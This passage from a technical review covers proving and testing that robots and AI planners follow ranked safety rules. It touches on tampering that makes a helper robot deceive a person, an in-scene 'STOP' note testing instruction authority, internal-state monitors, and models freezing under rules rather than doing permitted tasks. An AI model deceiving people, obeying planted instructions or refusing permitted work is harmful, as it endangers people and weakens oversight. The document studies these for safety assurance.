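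On 150 scenarios from Waymo's recorded driving data, the planner's median planning time was 28 milliseconds. The longest was 104 milliseconds, with a 90-millisecond limit on the solver. Average compliance with sixteen safety and regulatory rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. This shortfall grew to 0.91 points when every tier had a weight of $10^4$, and to 1.03 points when every tier had a weight of $10^8$. Ordering the weights therefore improved average compliance, even though it did not amount to a ranking. Some losses are not visible in the average. Compliance with the rule against driving onto non-traversable surfaces fell by 2.9 points, mostly in the hardest scenes.

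All the rules in a tier share one slack at each moment, and the safety tier mixes collision limits in square metres with road-edge limits in metres. A plan that passes close enough to another vehicle to need a slack of 1 can therefore also cross the road edge by up to a metre without further penalty. In 11.9% of cases, the solver reached its time limit and returned its best attempt so far, so any proof about the optimum does not apply to those plans.

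At every step, the controller logs how far the plan exceeded each limit. Across the test runs, plans exceeded the collision limit in 2.5% of steps and the route limit in about 17%. An investigator could use such a log to find out which rule the plan had broken before an accident.

### Packing the ranking into one number

Weights can reproduce a ranking exactly if each score has a limited number of steps, as Dennis and colleagues pointed out for decision modules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* uses this fact in a planner. It rounds each violation to a whole number of steps and gives each rule its own group of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. The score of a motion is

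$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{c}_i \, 2^{B_i}$$

where $\tilde{c}_i$ is the rounded violation of rule $i$ and $B_i$ is the number of binary digits that all the lower rules need together.

In the paper's example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Collision has one violation level, lack of progress has six and leaving the lane has three, so the score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. A plan that passes the vehicle and soon returns to its lane has violations of (0, 1, 1) and scores 5. Waiting behind the vehicle gives (0, 5, 0) and scores 20. A plan with a collision gives (1, 4, 0) and scores 48. The worst plan without a collision scores 27, so every plan with a collision ranks below it, however much progress the car makes. The paper proves that comparing these scores always gives the same order as comparing the rounded violations rule by rule.

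The proof concerns the rounded ranking, which can differ from the original. If two plans' progress rounds to the same step, the lane rule decides between them, even if one made slightly better progress. Rounding to fixed steps can therefore reverse the original order, but it cannot create a cycle. In 10,000 random test problems, finer steps made the resulting errors smaller.

The choice of steps can also remove distinctions that people care about. In the main experiments, the rule against collisions has only two values, kept or broken. If every plan includes a collision, the planner treats a light touch and a high-speed crash as equal and chooses by the next rule, making way for ambulances. The paper's method allows more steps, and the maker of a warehouse robot should use them.

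Rounding can also cause errors if there are too many rules or violation levels. Ordinary floating-point numbers in most programming languages store whole numbers exactly only up to 53 binary digits. The experiments used 12 rules, two with a single violation level and ten with 31, which takes 52 digits. Adding another rule with 31 levels would take 57, and rounding could then erase small differences on the lowest rule. The paper notes that libraries for larger whole numbers are widely available, but the maker has to use one.

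The planner searches for the lowest score by trying many random variations of its steering and acceleration, then concentrating on the better ones. It took 0.38 seconds on average in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. A cascade built on the same search took 4.9 seconds and found no acceptable plan in 51.3% of scenarios. The search method is partly responsible for that failure rate, because random samples rarely match the violation values fixed in the earlier stages. Where the cascade found a plan, the two methods gave almost equally good results.

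A random search with a limited number of samples cannot guarantee finding the best plan, and in the same experiments it often failed to. When the researchers ran five other solvers on the same scores, one called Frenetix found a strictly better plan in about 26% of scenarios. A maker could therefore truthfully say that its score has a proof while its planner fails to return the ranked optimum in a quarter of cases. An assessor should ask for separate evidence about the score and the search.

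### Searching for scenes where the planner fails

If there is no proof that the planner's search follows the ranking, the maker can look for cases where it fails. Chang and colleagues built the ScenicRules benchmark for this purpose. It describes traffic scenes in a language called Scenic, in which one program covers a range of speeds, distances and braking forces. They selected 200 common scenes that represent thousands of possible combinations of manoeuvres, and wrote 27 near-accident scenes from collision reports filed in California. A search program picks values for each scene, runs the simulation, and uses the result to choose values that are more likely to make the planner fail.

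The result is an error value, to which each broken rule adds $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. Breaking one rule therefore adds more than breaking all the rules below it combined. Chang and colleagues scale the total so that breaking every rule gives 1. They tested a simple planner that follows a set path and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 runs per scene.

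| Scenes | Driving software | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Path-following | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Trained | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Path-following | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Trained | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Path-following | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Trained | 96.5% | 0.252 |
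| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Path-following | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The path-following planner broke rules less often in common scenes but did much worse in near-accidents. A test on ordinary traffic alone would have missed this weakness. At about 20 seconds per run, testing one planner on all 227 scenes takes around 38 hours, so a maker could repeat the test after every major software change.

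A planner can break a rule and still follow the ranking if no better motion is available. In one of the benchmark's scenes, an oncoming car turns left across the planner's path. In one run, the planner's car hit it. In another, the planner's car swerved, left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road, which may have been the best option available. To show that a planner disobeyed the ranking, someone has to find a better motion that it could have chosen in the same scene. The maker can look for one offline, where time matters less, by running a slow cascade or a much longer random search on every scene with a high error value. If the search finds a better motion, the planner has failed to follow the ranking. Otherwise, the planner may have done as well as it could, or the search may also have missed a better motion.

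### From cars to the warehouse robot

The same mathematics applies to the warehouse robot. With a squared penalty on contact injury, the robot would slightly exceed its injury limit whenever doing so saved time. A linear penalty would enforce the limit exactly only while its weight was greater than the rate of gain from exceeding the limit. The numbers from the driving tests don't apply to the robot, because they depend on traffic rules, road layouts and the speed of cars. The driving rules also include nothing like the robot's duty to avert danger to someone else.

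Certificates would probably be short-lived in a warehouse as well, since workers keep moving in and out of range. The choice of route also breaks the convexity condition. If a worker stands in the middle of a wide aisle, the robot can pass on the left or on the right, but a blend of the two paths goes through the worker. A certificate might hold once the robot has chosen a side, but it can't show that the robot chose the correct side.

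Unlike a car, the robot can usually stop and wait while it plans. At 0.5 m/s it travels 19 centimetres in 0.38 seconds and more than 5 metres in 10.85 seconds, so a slow cascade is practical only if the robot stands still. In either case, its protective stop must not depend on the planner, because every delay before braking adds to the separation distance.

A simpler arrangement avoids having to prove that the planner finds the optimal plan. The planner runs a fast weighted search several times, starting from different routes. It passes the resulting plans to the verified decision module, along with the rest of the current plan and a plan to stop, and the module compares them strictly by the ranking. The existing proof covers that choice, so the robot never carries out a plan that ranks below stopping, as long as the scores are right. The maker must still show that the module usually receives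 at least one good plan, and can test this by searching for difficult scenes.

The proof is easier for the arm because, while the base is parked, task-priority control can rank distance from a worker's hands above the gripper's position and solve the full sequence of ranked tasks at every step.

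## Linking the proof to the running robot

A proof that the decision module follows the ranking is about a model, and people work next to a machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the connection between the two as

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the result proved about a model $m$ using design data $x$. $A$ is the set of assumptions about how the model matches the real world, and $u$ is the two together. If $\hat{G}$ and $A$ both hold, the guarantee $G$ applies to the real system $w$ in its environment $e$.

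Published proofs often leave out the assumptions that matter most here. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 54% concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. They suspect that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensors are accurate.

### Five assumptions and how they fail

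For the warehouse robot, a proof about ranked choice depends on at least five assumptions.

| Assumption | Example of failure | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect everyone nearby | A rack hides a worker | The scores look normal, but a different kind of sensor may disagree |
| The software predicts harm correctly | A worker turns back instead of walking on | People keep turning up outside the positions predicted a second earlier |
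| The candidate actions include a good one | The planner runs out of time | The winner scores badly on a high rule, and a longer search finds something better |
| The robot carries out commands in time | The brakes wear, or the computer is overloaded | Measured speed lags behind commanded speed |
| The stored ranking is the approved one | An update swaps two rules | Each decision fits the stored ranking, which no longer matches the approved copy |

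Failing to detect a worker and ranking the rules wrongly are the hardest failures to notice, because the robot's records, including its decision log, look normal in both cases.

### The 2014 rescue experiment

The early rescue experiment with small wheeled robots showed that good detection and a sensible list of actions are not always enough. Winfield, Blum and Liu ran it in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena and described it in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Robot A had to reach a goal without entering a 60-centimetre square "hole" that existed only in software. Other robots represented people. They could not sense the hole and drove straight at it, but they swerved to avoid collisions, so robot A could save one by moving into its path.

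Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for robot A, looking ten seconds ahead for each. It assumed that the "people" would keep moving in a straight line. An external tracking system supplied everyone's position, so robot A did not have to find anyone with its own sensors.

On its own, robot A avoided the hole in every run. With one "person" in the arena, it rescued them every time. The predictions were not perfect, but the laptop restarted them from fresh positions every half second, and the errors shrank as the robots approached each other.

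The researchers then added a second "person", at the same distance from the hole as the first, and made 33 runs.

| "People" saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

Robot A therefore saved at least one "person" in about 58% of runs. Winfield (2014) explains in the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* that it had time to save one in the other runs too. In those runs, it would set off towards one, detect danger to the other, change course and reach neither. The successes came from noise, because small differences in starting times and positions made one danger appear before the other. Winfield and colleagues had left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should decide what it should be.

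In those 14 runs, the positions were accurate and the list of moves contained a rescue. Repeating the decision every half second caused the trouble. A proof about a single choice therefore needs the added assumption that the robot sticks with a rescue long enough to finish it. The switching margin suggested earlier for two workers in danger would help, and so would a monitor that counts switches.

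### Why the grid-world model gave different numbers

Dennis and colleagues modelled this experiment on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker could not prove that nobody ever fell in. It did prove, for each human, that they never fell if the robot believed they were in danger and that it had a safe path to them. A second tool, PRISM, calculated that the first human never fell and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875.

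| Outcome | Grid model | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one saved | 100% | 58% |
| Both saved | 28% | 9% |

The 71.9% results mostly from the robot's first move. Neither human was in danger before moving, so the robot always began by going to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. From there, the hole lay between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that a random choice among equally good squares would have changed the result.

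Rescue was also too easy in the model. The robot could cross the whole grid in one step, so it could not lose time by turning back and forth, which is how the real robot failed. The "people" moved at random in the model but steadily in the arena. The model's decision program used a strict order of priorities, while the real robot's used a weighted sum. The probability is exact for the grid, but it is very weak evidence of what would happen in the arena.

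### An error budget for the warehouse robot

Two errors that are harmless separately can together reverse a comparison on the first rule. Suppose the warehouse robot can wait or deliver a crate through the north or south aisle. It measures contact injury by how many centimetres its smallest gap to a worker falls short of 1.20 metres. The real gaps would be 1.22 metres in the north aisle and 1.00 metre in the south.

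The robot's estimate of each worker's position can be wrong by 5 centimetres. Its data are also 0.1 seconds old, and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 centimetres in that time. The worker in the south aisle is walking towards the robot's route, while the one in the north aisle is standing still. The table gives the scores in centimetres, assuming the most misleading position errors.

| Option | Correct score | Position error only | Delay only | Both errors | Both errors, with margin |
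|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North aisle | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| South aisle | 20 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot ranks the south aisle above the north only if both errors occur, and it then also ranks the south aisle equal to waiting. If nobody else is in danger, the rule about obeying staff breaks the tie in favour of delivering, and the robot passes the worker 20 centimetres too close.

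The margin that prevents this is the sum of the two errors:

$$0.05 + 1.6 \times 0.1 = 0.21 \text{ metres}$$

If the software gives a score of zero only when the estimated gap is at least 1.41 metres, any option that scores zero leaves an actual gap of at least 1.20 metres. Waiting is then the only option that scores zero, so the robot waits.

The margin does not restore the correct order of the two aisles. Two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions, so a difference between them is reliable only if it exceeds 0.42 metres. Treating smaller differences as ties would bring back the risk of circular comparisons. It is better to add the margin to the cut-off and always keep a safe option on the list.

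This makes the robot wait unnecessarily, because the north aisle was fine. Halving the delay would cut the margin by 8 centimetres, while perfect position measurement would cut it by only 5.

Similar terms appear in a computer-checked proof by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They proved that a robot is never moving when a collision happens, provided it brakes unless the gap is greater than

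$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon(v + V)\right) + \Delta$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking rate, $V$ the person's top speed, $\varepsilon$ the longest time between decisions, $A$ the robot's maximum acceleration and $\Delta$ the position error. At 0.5 m/s, with the braking rate used for the separation distance, decisions every 0.1 seconds and a position error of 5 centimetres, the warehouse robot needs 0.54 metres if it cannot accelerate between decisions. If it can accelerate at 1 m/s², it needs 0.61 metres. A software update that lets the robot accelerate faster can therefore use up a margin that nobody meant to change.

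### Monitors built from the assumptions

Makers can turn many of these assumptions into runtime monitors. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, used a model checker to show that a delivery robot would always stop before a collision if obstacles moved no faster than 0.2 m/s. They then added a monitor that made the robot brake when it saw anything faster.

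In simulation, the monitor kept the robot safe at some speeds above 0.2 m/s, but not when obstacles were much faster. Collisions also happened at permitted speeds when the robot reacted only to obstacles very close to it. The reaction distance was therefore another assumption that the speed monitor did not check.

In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) show how to use the safety proof to derive a monitor that reacts in time. For example, a requirement to stay one foot away from other cars becomes a requirement to keep a stopping distance that depends on speed.

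They also proved that the system stays safe if the monitor rejects a bad command before it reaches the motors and the fallback substitutes one that the proof allows. Safety is harder to guarantee when the physical world departs from the model, for example because the wheels slip. The guarantee then requires the fallback to act from the moment the slip begins, but sensors can detect a slip only after it has started.

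Engineers can generate some monitors automatically. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a compiler that turns the environmental assumptions in a robot's task specification into a monitor. The monitor checks each observed change, such as an obstacle moving from a walkway into an aisle, against those assumptions. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) applies the same idea to a simulated Mars rover, whose monitors check whether the running system meets the assumptions of an earlier proof.

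Some assumptions cannot be monitored this way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if the software correctly translates physical events into the symbols the monitor uses. A monitor that reads the camera software's list of workers can't detect that someone is missing from it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out what engineers should specify for each monitored condition. For the delay in the error budget, the entries might be:

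- Assumption: position data are never more than 0.1 seconds old.
- Signal: the time stamp of the latest camera picture, which the monitor reads every 0.02 seconds.
- Threshold: 0.08 seconds, so that the monitor reacts before the data reach the limit.
- Response and deadline: the robot starts braking before the data are 0.1 seconds old.
- Authority: the shift supervisor confirms the cause before the robot restarts.

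The paper also recommends watching for gradual decline, such as more frequent replanning or safety interventions, even when no single event counts as a failure.

### What to do when an assumption fails

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey of developers in which the most common way to handle a violation was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control (20%) and autonomous action (16%). A message to an operator is useful, but it arrives too late to protect someone a metre away, so the robot needs to respond automatically first.

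A protective stop is the usual fallback, but it isn't always enough. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a robot can satisfy their basic safety property and still stop where nobody can avoid hitting it. They therefore proved a stronger property, which leaves other vehicles room to react and brake. For example, a forklift travelling at 3 m/s needs 5.25 metres to stop if its driver takes a second to react and it brakes at 2 m/s². It will hit the warehouse robot if the robot stops 4 metres in front of it.

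The response should depend on which assumption has failed:

- If position data are late, the robot can slow down and widen its margins, then stop if the delay continues.
- If two sensors disagree about whether someone is there, it should act as if someone is.
- If the planner finds nothing good, the robot can use the stopping plan that is always on the list.
- If the brakes are weaker than assumed, it needs a lower speed limit until someone repairs them.
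- If the ranking doesn't match the approved copy, it should stop and stay out of service.

The maker should set these responses in advance. Otherwise, the decision module would have to choose a fallback using scores that the failure has made unreliable.

Stopping also doesn't mean the robot can safely continue. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that interrupts a task while carrying a mug. It might set the mug down if a suitable surface is within reach, but it must check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before proposing another movement.

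### Safe-ROS: a verified stop on a real robot

Benjumea and colleagues designed Safe-ROS, the architecture of the inspection robot described earlier, for nuclear sites. Its navigation software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework. An "orchestrator" passes the velocity commands to the wheels unless the separate safety program, which reacts to obstacles within 5 centimetres, has ordered a stop, in which case the orchestrator sends a speed of zero.

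They verified the safety program and the orchestrator separately. AJPF, the model checker that Bremner and colleagues used for their decision module, confirmed that whenever the safety program believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. They wrote a simplified version of the orchestrator in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that this version sends zero velocity after a stop order and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

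These proofs cover less of the robot than they might seem to:

- "Eventually" sets no deadline. At 0.5 m/s, the warehouse robot would travel the full 5 centimetres during its reaction time, before the brakes did anything.
- The safety program adds the belief "stopped" itself, immediately after ordering the stop. A robot with broken brakes would still satisfy the property.
- The verification code printed in the paper generates the belief "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the full code does the same, the property passes without testing the stop at all. The code is public, so an assessor can check.
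- In the Dafny version, a stop lasts until a message cancels it. The paper describes the real orchestrator as resuming when stop orders cease. The proof therefore doesn't cover how the robot restarts.

The tests provide some of the missing evidence. In a simulated nuclear store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety program stopped it near walls and objects so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation settings, but the program still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold, although the researchers do not report the number of runs.

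The navigation software and the safety program share a laser scanner and a computer. If dirt covers the scanner, neither can detect an obstacle. Writing the programs in different languages reduces the chance of a shared software error but does not prevent this failure. Benjumea and colleagues want a final version to have separate processors and redundant sensors. The maker of the warehouse robot should do the same for the decision module and the protective stop.

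### Protecting the stored ranking

A small change to the stored ranking can greatly change how a robot treats people. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with two humanoid robots and a simple game. One robot played a person choosing between two buttons. The other knew which button was correct, predicted where the "person" was heading, and pointed out the right button if necessary.

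Changing one line of code made the helper take the reward for itself, and a different change to the same line made it mislead the "person" into losing. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this risk is inherent, because a robot that can predict how to help someone can use the same predictions to harm them.

They describe three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in harmful behaviour, a user or engineer could change the settings by mistake or on purpose, or an attacker could break in. They think explicit rules make a robot especially vulnerable, because so few rules control so much of its behaviour. They conclude that there are serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots at all.

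The experiment shows how small a harmful change can be, but not how likely one is, since the researchers had full access to their own code. A short list of rules is easier to compare with an approved copy than a large learned model. If the protective stop runs on separate hardware, and nobody can alter it through the software that stores the ranking, a corrupted ranking is less dangerous because the robot would still stop before reaching a worker, though it might ignore one in danger.

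Vanderelst and Winfield suggest removing user-adjustable settings, encrypting the rules, and having the robot authenticate them with a secure server. They accept that a determined attacker could steal the keys. They propose that a robot that fails the check keep running without its ethical rules. This could work if the robot is already safe without the ranking, and the ranking only makes it perform rescues as well. If the maker relies on the ranking to prevent injuries, a robot that fails the check should not move.

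The approved copy must include the violation measures, the cut-offs and the comparison code as well as the order of the rules. The maker can protect the whole package with a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the contents. The robot should check the signature whenever it starts and at intervals while it runs, and record the ranking's version with every decision.

A signature can't reveal a mistake that someone approved, so the robot should also work through a few stored decisions with known answers each time it starts. The loading-bay example would be a good test case. With the approved ranking, the decision module chooses to drive into the gap and sound the horn. If someone had swapped the first two rules, it would choose to push the worker with the arm, and the robot would fail the test before leaving its parking bay.

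## Testing a learned model that has been given ranked rules

The proofs so far all depend on a decision module whose comparison code an engineer can read. Many newer robots plan their tasks with a large language model or use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. A maker can put the ranking into such a model's prompt or train the model to follow it. Either way, the model contains no separate function that compares two actions rule by rule, so a model checker has nothing to search, and most of the evidence has to come from watching what the model does.

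Tests measure a learned model's tendency to follow the ranking. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) defines a model's priority between two values as a probability that depends on the context. A model that favours safety over obedience in one context may do the opposite in another. A strict ranking requires the higher rule to take precedence in every context, and tests cannot cover every context.

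The hand-written module was easy to search because it received only the results of comparisons, which gave 81 cases for two actions and four rules. A learned model receives pictures and words, so each of those cases includes countless different scenes. A test with 3,000 scenes would try each case about 37 times.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind on "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that a maker puts at the start of a model's prompt. The team also built the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models judge instructions to robots. For one part, they took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, used software to add something dangerous, such as a small child next to the robot, and generated good and bad instructions for the new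 scene. Other parts use American hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. People labelled 1,140 of the validation questions.

The researchers asked each model whether an instruction was undesirable or, if the model had been given a constitution, whether the instruction violated it. They then compared the answers with people's labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 85.1% of the time with Asimov's three laws, a difference of about 17 questions if every labelled question counts equally. On the injury questions alone, the laws lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%.

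None of these scores shows whether the models followed the order of the laws, because an instruction to hit someone violates the laws whether the rule against injury comes first or last. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) has the same limitation. It puts four ranked laws of robotics into a prompt, but its judging model labels an answer "non-ethical" if it breaks any of them. In the loading-bay example, each of the warehouse robot's four options breaks at least one rule, so this judge would reject them all, including the one the robot should choose under the ranking.

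Sermanet and colleagues also tried to repair rules automatically. A language model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, then writes an amendment. Asimov's first law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model amended it to require minimising harm. This makes the law more usable but replaces an absolute prohibition with a trade-off. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the three laws' agreement with people from 85.1% to 81.5%, although it helped some other constitutions. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting and resolving conflicts between rules to future work.

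### Newer benchmarks and current robot models

The second version of the benchmark tests whether models respect a robot's physical limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and a constraint, and asked them to point to objects that met the constraint. For example, one constraint was that each arm can lift 10 kg and the robot must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg. Across 164 such tasks, the models of September 2025 violated the constraint 38.6% to 75% of the time.

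The same models were much better at recognising danger than at judging how an action would affect it. The three strongest identified the likely type of injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging an action's effect on the risk was about 74%. Applying a ranking requires the second ability, because it involves comparing actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports a similar gap in AgentSafe, a test based on Asimov's laws, in which many agents noticed hazards but still planned unsafely.

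Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested planning directly with 12,279 tasks. In one, a person tells the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task, but putting it in a drawer also keeps it from the child. Each task defines its dangers in a formal language, so a program can check every plan without using another model as a judge.

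The benchmark tested 23 models on 1,044 of its harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plan was dangerous on about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but almost one in five of its workable plans triggered a danger. Among 18 open models, planning success ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the rate of avoiding danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. A larger model may therefore complete more tasks safely mainly because more of its plans work. It counts a plan as unsafe if the plan triggers any danger, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model accepts a small harm to prevent a greater one.

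Benchmarks for vision-language-action models test the movements themselves. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 scenarios in 13 hazard categories, including excessive force, steps in the wrong order and contradictory instructions. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) calculates the robustness of each safety clause throughout a run, much as signal temporal logic does for a timed rule. In one example, a robot completed its task but pressed too hard for a single control step. With a separate score for each clause, an assessor could compare two runs rule by rule in ranked order, which a single mark for "safe" doesn't allow.

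In July 2026, Google DeepMind released its current robot reasoning model, which plans tasks and passes them to a separate model that controls the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also halted a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's tools and asks for human help when it is unsure.

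Even with these abilities, the model can't substitute for a protective stop. In a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, its average error was 0.96 seconds. If an error of that size delayed braking, the warehouse robot, at 1.0 m/s, would need another 2.5 metres of separation. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The company's safety framework, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards because no single layer is a perfect barrier.

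### Tests that set one rule against another

A test of whether a model follows a ranking has to create a conflict. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, Potham (2025) told six language models to reach a green square on a four-by-four grid and included in the prompt one rule marked as the highest priority. In half of the scenarios, the model could reach the square only by breaking the rule, while in the rest it could reach the square and still keep the rule. Potham ran each scenario ten times with the rule and ten times without it, for 1,440 runs in all. The table gives the share of runs in which each model kept the rule.

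| Model | Never step on red tiles | Never pick up the blue key | Pick up the ball before opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the high scores reflect inability. Llama 4 Scout kept the blue-key rule more often than Maverick because it generally failed to pick anything up. Potham suspects that the models all kept the third rule because it requires an action instead of forbidding one. But opening a door takes several correct steps, so inability might explain part of that result too.

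The runs without the rule help to separate obedience from incompetence. In a scenario with an easy detour around the red tiles, the models reached the goal 80% of the time without the rule and 14% with it. With the rule, many got stuck instead of taking the detour. A warehouse robot that froze whenever a rule applied would do well at avoiding contact injury but would not help the worker walking towards the edge of the loading bay.

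These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Potham also never reversed the priority order, so a model that already tended to act cautiously would pass even if the stated order had no effect on it.

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) reversed the stated priority between two values. They gave five fairly small chat models requests in which two values conflicted, such as a request for instructions on knocking down a wasp nest. One version of the prompt ranked avoiding harm above usefulness, and the other reversed that order, while the request stayed the same. Another language model then scored how well each reply preserved each value. If the stated priority controls the reply, reversing it should also reverse which value the reply preserves better.

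For three of the sixteen pairs of values, including honesty against wellbeing, the models often didn't follow the priority stated in the prompt. In three of the models, the direction of the priority alone predicted most violations, which implies that those models usually favoured the same value whatever the prompt said. Conflicts between two protective values were also harder to score. In the Qwen models, only 46% of replies to six such pairs clearly favoured one side, compared with 81% in the main set of pairs. The warehouse ranking has two protective rules at the top, so its most important comparison may be the hardest to test.

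Che and Wu could also partly predict whether a reply would break the priority from the model's internal state just before it began to reply. Given one case that would break the priority and one that would keep it, they could tell which was which 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for a classifier that used only the text. A maker could build a runtime monitor on this, but the monitor would be another statistical predictor that needed testing.

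The testers also have to agree beforehand on which behavior is correct. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) instructed a real robot to stack cups while a note reading STOP was in view of its camera. The robot's model followed the instruction to stack, and the benchmark counts this as correct because the note had no authority. But in a warehouse, a stop sign across an aisle should probably override a delivery order.

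Much research on priorities in language models ranks the sources of instructions rather than harms. Under this "instruction hierarchy", the developer's instructions override the user's. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to work out which instruction takes precedence. In its example, the developer has specified Asimov's laws and the user asks the model to silence all fire alarms at night. The hierarchy puts the laws above the request, but it can't determine which of two workers a robot should rescue.

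*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports earlier tests in which models' accuracy fell steadily as the ranking gained levels. Leading models also lost about eight percentage points when the prompt expressed the same order in a different numerical form. Prompts that stress priority can also have side effects. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which includes prompts telling a model to follow the highest-priority instruction, found that system prompts mostly shift how often a model gives one answer over another, and have less effect on its ability to tell cases apart. Tests therefore need to include scenes in which the robot should carry on working.

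For the warehouse robot, testers could start with a simulation of the loading-bay scene and reverse the first two rules in the prompt. The robot should then push the worker instead of driving into the gap. Reversing the last two rules should change nothing, because the second rule already determines the choice. The testers could then raise the damage caused by driving into the gap from 2 to 12,000. A model that follows a strict ranking will still drive into the gap, while one that weighs the rules against each other will stop doing so once the damage is high enough. Testers could also repeat each scene with different wording, and with the rules printed in a different order but labelled with the same priorities, to see how much the result depends on presentation.

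### How many hours without a failure

Even a perfect test result leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$.

The next table applies this to the sizes of real tests. *ShieldVLA* (2026), for example, evaluates a safety training method for robot models by running each of 200 simulated household tasks once. The last column is hypothetical except for o4 mini's perfect score.

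| Test | Trials | Upper bound if there were no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Potham, one model with the rules on | 120 | 2.5% |
| Jindal and colleagues, physical constraints | 164 | 1.8% |
| *ShieldVLA* | 200 | 1.5% |
| Jindal and colleagues, videos | 287 | 1.0% |
| Jindal and colleagues, written injury scenarios | 319 | 0.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | 12,279 | 0.024% |

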